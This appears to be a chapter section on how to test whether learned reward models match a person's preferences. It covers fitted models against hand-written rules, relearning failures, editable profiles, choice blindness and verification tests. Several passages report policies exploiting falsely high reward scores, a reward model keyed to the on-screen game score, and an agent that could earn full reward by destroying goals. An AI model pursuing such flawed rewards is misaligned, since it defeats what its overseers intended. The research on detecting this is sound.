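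Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked people to choose between two models of their own preferences instead of between outcomes. *WeBuildAI* worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from shops to organizations such as food pantries. Staff, volunteers, donors and recipients each helped to build a model of who should get a donation. One version was a reward model fitted to the participant's choices between pairs of possible recipients. The other was a scoring rule the participant wrote by hand, giving points for factors such as travel time and poverty.

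Fifteen people then had to choose which version represented them better. The researchers labeled the versions "Model X" and "Model Y" and drew both as graphs. Out of 50 new comparisons, they went through every one where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten people chose the fitted model and five chose their own rule.

This choice was not fully blind. Participants saw how often each model had matched their answers, so their choices are not independent of held-out accuracy. Some may also have recognized their own scoring rule in the graphs. The fitted model was often more recent too, because 13 people had answered more questions after writing their rules. If writing the rules had changed their minds, only the fitted model would have reflected the change.

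Even so, at least one person chose the less accurate model. Accuracy figures are available for 14 people, including all five who chose their own rule. On average, the fitted model predicted 83% of the new answers and the rule 78%, and the rule did at least as well as the fitted model for only four of the 14. Someone who chose a less accurate rule may have made a mistake, or may have thought that the rule expressed their values and that some of their answers failed to follow it. A test that scores models only by the person's choices assumes the second explanation is false.

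### Taking the reward to a new setting

A person may be happy with what a robot does now even though its reward model is badly wrong. Given handovers A, B and C, the speed-only weights pick A, which is the best of the three, so a blind test would reveal no fault in them. If the robot moves to a cramped kitchen where B, C and D are possible but A is not, the same weights pick B and lose 1.5 points compared with D.

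Testing the robot's chosen behavior in one setting can show only that the reward ranks the right option highest in that setting, no matter how many trials the researcher runs.

McKinney and colleagues (2023) studied relearning failures, which show how this can happen even when the task stays the same. They trained a first policy alongside the reward model, and simulated users with a known reward compared examples of that policy's behavior. They then trained new policies on the finished reward.

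In one task, a simulated two-legged animal had to run. The researchers varied how long the first policy trained between rounds of questions, while keeping the number of questions the same. Longer training improved the first policy but made new policies trained on the learned reward worse. They attribute this to the comparisons a skilled policy generates, which are mostly between good runs. The reward model then learns little about the clumsy movements that every new policy starts with, and it can give those movements misleading rewards.

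In a simpler task, a simulated agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. The first policy rarely visited the other room, so the reward model's scores there were close to arbitrary, and some were higher than any in the rewarded room. Several new policies pursued these falsely high scores and earned almost no real reward. Averaging five separately trained reward models prevented this, since they rarely made the same errors. Averaging hardly affected the first policy, so a researcher who tested only that policy would have missed the benefit.

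These were small simulated tasks, and McKinney and colleagues caution that the same remedies may not work on a larger scale. Language models have shown signs of the problem too. McKinney and colleagues cite Yuntao Bai and colleagues, who found that a reward model predicted people's choices less well among the replies it scored highly. The weak results that *RewardBench 2* reported for mismatched starting models are a more recent example.

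To test a personal reward model, researchers should freeze the learned reward, use it to choose or train new behavior in a setting that supplied none of the training questions, and then ask the person to compare the results blind. No finite number of settings can rule out every failure, but researchers can at least pick settings where reward models that fit the data equally well would lead to different behavior.

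### Letting people read and edit the inferred preferences

People can check the inferred preferences directly instead of judging the results. This is difficult with most modern reward models because they have thousands of weights that the person can't interpret.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, developed a way to translate such weights into sentences. A language model lists reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses those reasons into a small number of named dimensions, such as emotional depth and humor for movies. It also compares the options on each dimension, and a statistical fit uses these comparisons to find the matching direction in the reward model's feature space. The person's preferences are then represented by ten named weights, which the system can put into sentences, for example that the person likes highly emotional movies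 or would rather skip them.

The researchers tested this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose movies. Everyone made 20 choices. After each choice, some participants saw the three strongest inferences from it. One group could confirm or remove each inference, and another could change its level on a five-point scale from "skip" to "love". The system combined these edits with the choices to fit a new model.

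The table compares this model with one that used the same ten dimensions but ignored the edits. Participants compared the two resulting profiles on a six-point scale, and a positive number means they preferred the edited one.

| Choices | Type of editing | Change in held-out accuracy | Preference for the edited profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | Confirm or remove | +4.5 points | +0.47 |
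| Moral dilemmas | Change the level | +2.3 points | +0.64 |
| Movies | Confirm or remove | −0.7 points | +1.07 |
| Movies | Change the level | +2.6 points | +1.37 |

Editing improved prediction in three of the four cases, and the small drop in the fourth could easily be due to chance. It helped most when the system had seen only a few choices. The named dimensions helped more than the edits. Without any editing, using them instead of ten random directions raised accuracy by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 points for movies.

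How much people liked the edited profile was a poor guide to its accuracy. Participants who confirmed or removed statements about movies clearly preferred the edited profile and rated its predictions more highly, although it predicted their choices no better. One likely reason is that the edited profile repeated what they had just told the system, which would make their approval partly circular.

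Accuracy and approval can't be compared exactly because the two columns describe slightly different models. Participants judged profiles that the system produced live, using fixed settings that gave the edits too much influence. The accuracy figures come from settings that the researchers later tuned on other participants. The edits could also leak information about hidden choices into the accuracy test. Each statement was an inference from a particular choice, so a researcher who hides that choice from the model also has to hide the edits to its statements.

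### Approving a description that is wrong

Experiments on choice blindness give a stronger reason to doubt people's approval. In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. In 3 of 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of the switches at the time, and 70% were still undetected when the experiment ended. Some people defended their supposed choice by pointing to features that only the rejected face had.

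In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with chatbot replies. Fifty people each made 20 choices between two replies. For four of each person's choices, the page that asked for their reasons showed the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not object in 91% of these 200 cases. One participant chose a reply that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

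The experiment shows that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that the preference being explained is the person's own. It doesn't support Wu's broader conclusion that the preferences used to train chatbots depend on how researchers ask for them. The participants' original choices were intact until the researcher switched them, so the failure to object doesn't show that those choices were wrong. Many of the pairs may also have been close to ties, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time.

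People may also notice more than they mention. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a version in which 41 people chose between color photographs on a screen, and the researchers switched eight of their choices. Participants objected to 56% of the switches at once. When the researchers later revealed the trick and asked which pictures had been wrong, participants identified enough others to bring the total to 92%. They rarely named a picture that had not been switched, so they weren't guessing. Their pupils widened at switched pictures even when they said nothing.

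Ten people never objected during the experiment. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for pictures they had not chosen. In a second experiment with black-and-white faces, total detection was lower, at 72%, so real failures to notice may be more common when the options look alike.

When a person approves a wrong description, the researcher can't tell from the approval whether the person missed the error or noticed it and politely ignored it. People who notice but stay silent may speak up if the researcher tells them that some statements are probably wrong and asks them to find those. This request won't help people who don't notice the errors, so they need a different remedy.

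Researchers can measure both problems together by including deliberately wrong descriptions. For example, they can show each person several complete profiles in random order: their own, another participant's, and one with some of the main preferences reversed. If people call their own profile accurate 85% of the time and a stranger's 75%, most of that approval has nothing to do with the individual. A statement such as "likes well-made movies" will suit nearly everyone.

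A second method is to plant a few false statements in a profile that the person is editing. Suppose people correct only 30% of the planted errors, and change 2 of the 20 statements that the model produced. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, the model may have made six or seven errors, so the researcher shouldn't conclude that the 18 unchanged statements are all right.

Planting errors takes some care because nobody has a list of the person's true preferences, and reversing a statement makes it false only if the original was right. The safest statements to reverse are those that the person's own choices have supported many times. The researcher should show the false statements only after collecting all the choices needed for other tests. Wu cites studies in which people who had accepted a switched choice later tended to choose in line with it, so a false profile could change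 the preferences it is meant to test. Participants should learn about the deception afterward, as they did in both of these recent experiments.

### Questions for the model

Besides judging what a model does or how someone describes it, the person can question the model directly. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a driving test, with a few well-chosen questions to decide whether a robot is fit to act for someone.

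They assume that the robot always acts optimally for its own reward, and that this reward and the person's are weighted sums of the same features. Asking the robot which of two behaviors it prefers then rules out a range of possible weights. Some questions are unnecessary. If the person's favorite of the four handovers is D, it is enough to ask whether the robot prefers D to A and D to C, because any weights that pass both questions also rank D above B. The speed-only weights fail the first question.

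The weights (0.7, 1) correctly pass the test, because a robot that uses them will choose D. But if D were not available, the robot would wrongly choose B, so a short test like this shows only that a robot will choose correctly among the options the test was designed for.

The test can cover far more in an ideal case. Brown and colleagues prove that two specially constructed environments are enough to check a robot for every environment with the same possible situations and true reward. But the tester must know that reward, be able to build any environment, and be able to see everything the robot would do in it, which rules out someone who knows only some of their own choices.

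For such people, a program has to build the test from their earlier answers. In a driving simulation with a simulated person, some of these tests classified every candidate reward correctly, and one of them needed only 6 of the 100 questions the person had answered. A pilot with real people's answers reached 72% accuracy. Nobody knows those people's true rewards, so the 72% must have been measured against some stand-in for them.

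Noise is a serious problem for short tests. If 10% of a person's answers are slips, a six-question test has a 47% chance of containing at least one, and a robot with exactly the right reward would then fail. Brown and colleagues suggest leaving out questions on which the two behaviors seem almost equally good. This makes slips less likely, but the test then also passes robots that would get those questions wrong.

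Researchers can also inspect a reward model for signs that it relies on the wrong features. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* does this with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the score, and with counterfactual inputs, situations altered by hand to test a specific suspicion.

In one of its experiments, an agent had to reach a goal square, which disappeared from view when the agent covered it. A saliency map suggested that the reward model's output depended only on whether a goal was visible. When the researchers removed the goal from the picture, the model gave almost full reward, although the agent had not reached it. When there were two goals on the board and the agent reached one, the model gave almost no reward. In the video game *Seaquest*, another reward model turned out to rely on the score shown on the screen. Both models had learned from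 the true rewards, so human error did not cause these failures.

A reward model that uses the wrong cue may or may not lead to bad behavior. Policies trained on the faulty goal reward did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, even with two goals on the board. The faulty reward was still dangerous in principle, because an agent that found a way to destroy the goals would have received full reward for it.

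Counterfactual inputs are more useful for personal reward models when the person answers the same question as the model. For example, a researcher could show someone handover A next to a version with the same speed and one more point of caution. The speed-only weights give both the same score, which predicts an even split, while a person with the true weights will choose the more careful version 73% of the time. A real robot arm often can't change one property without affecting others, so the researcher may have to use a simulation, and the person then judges what they see on a screen.
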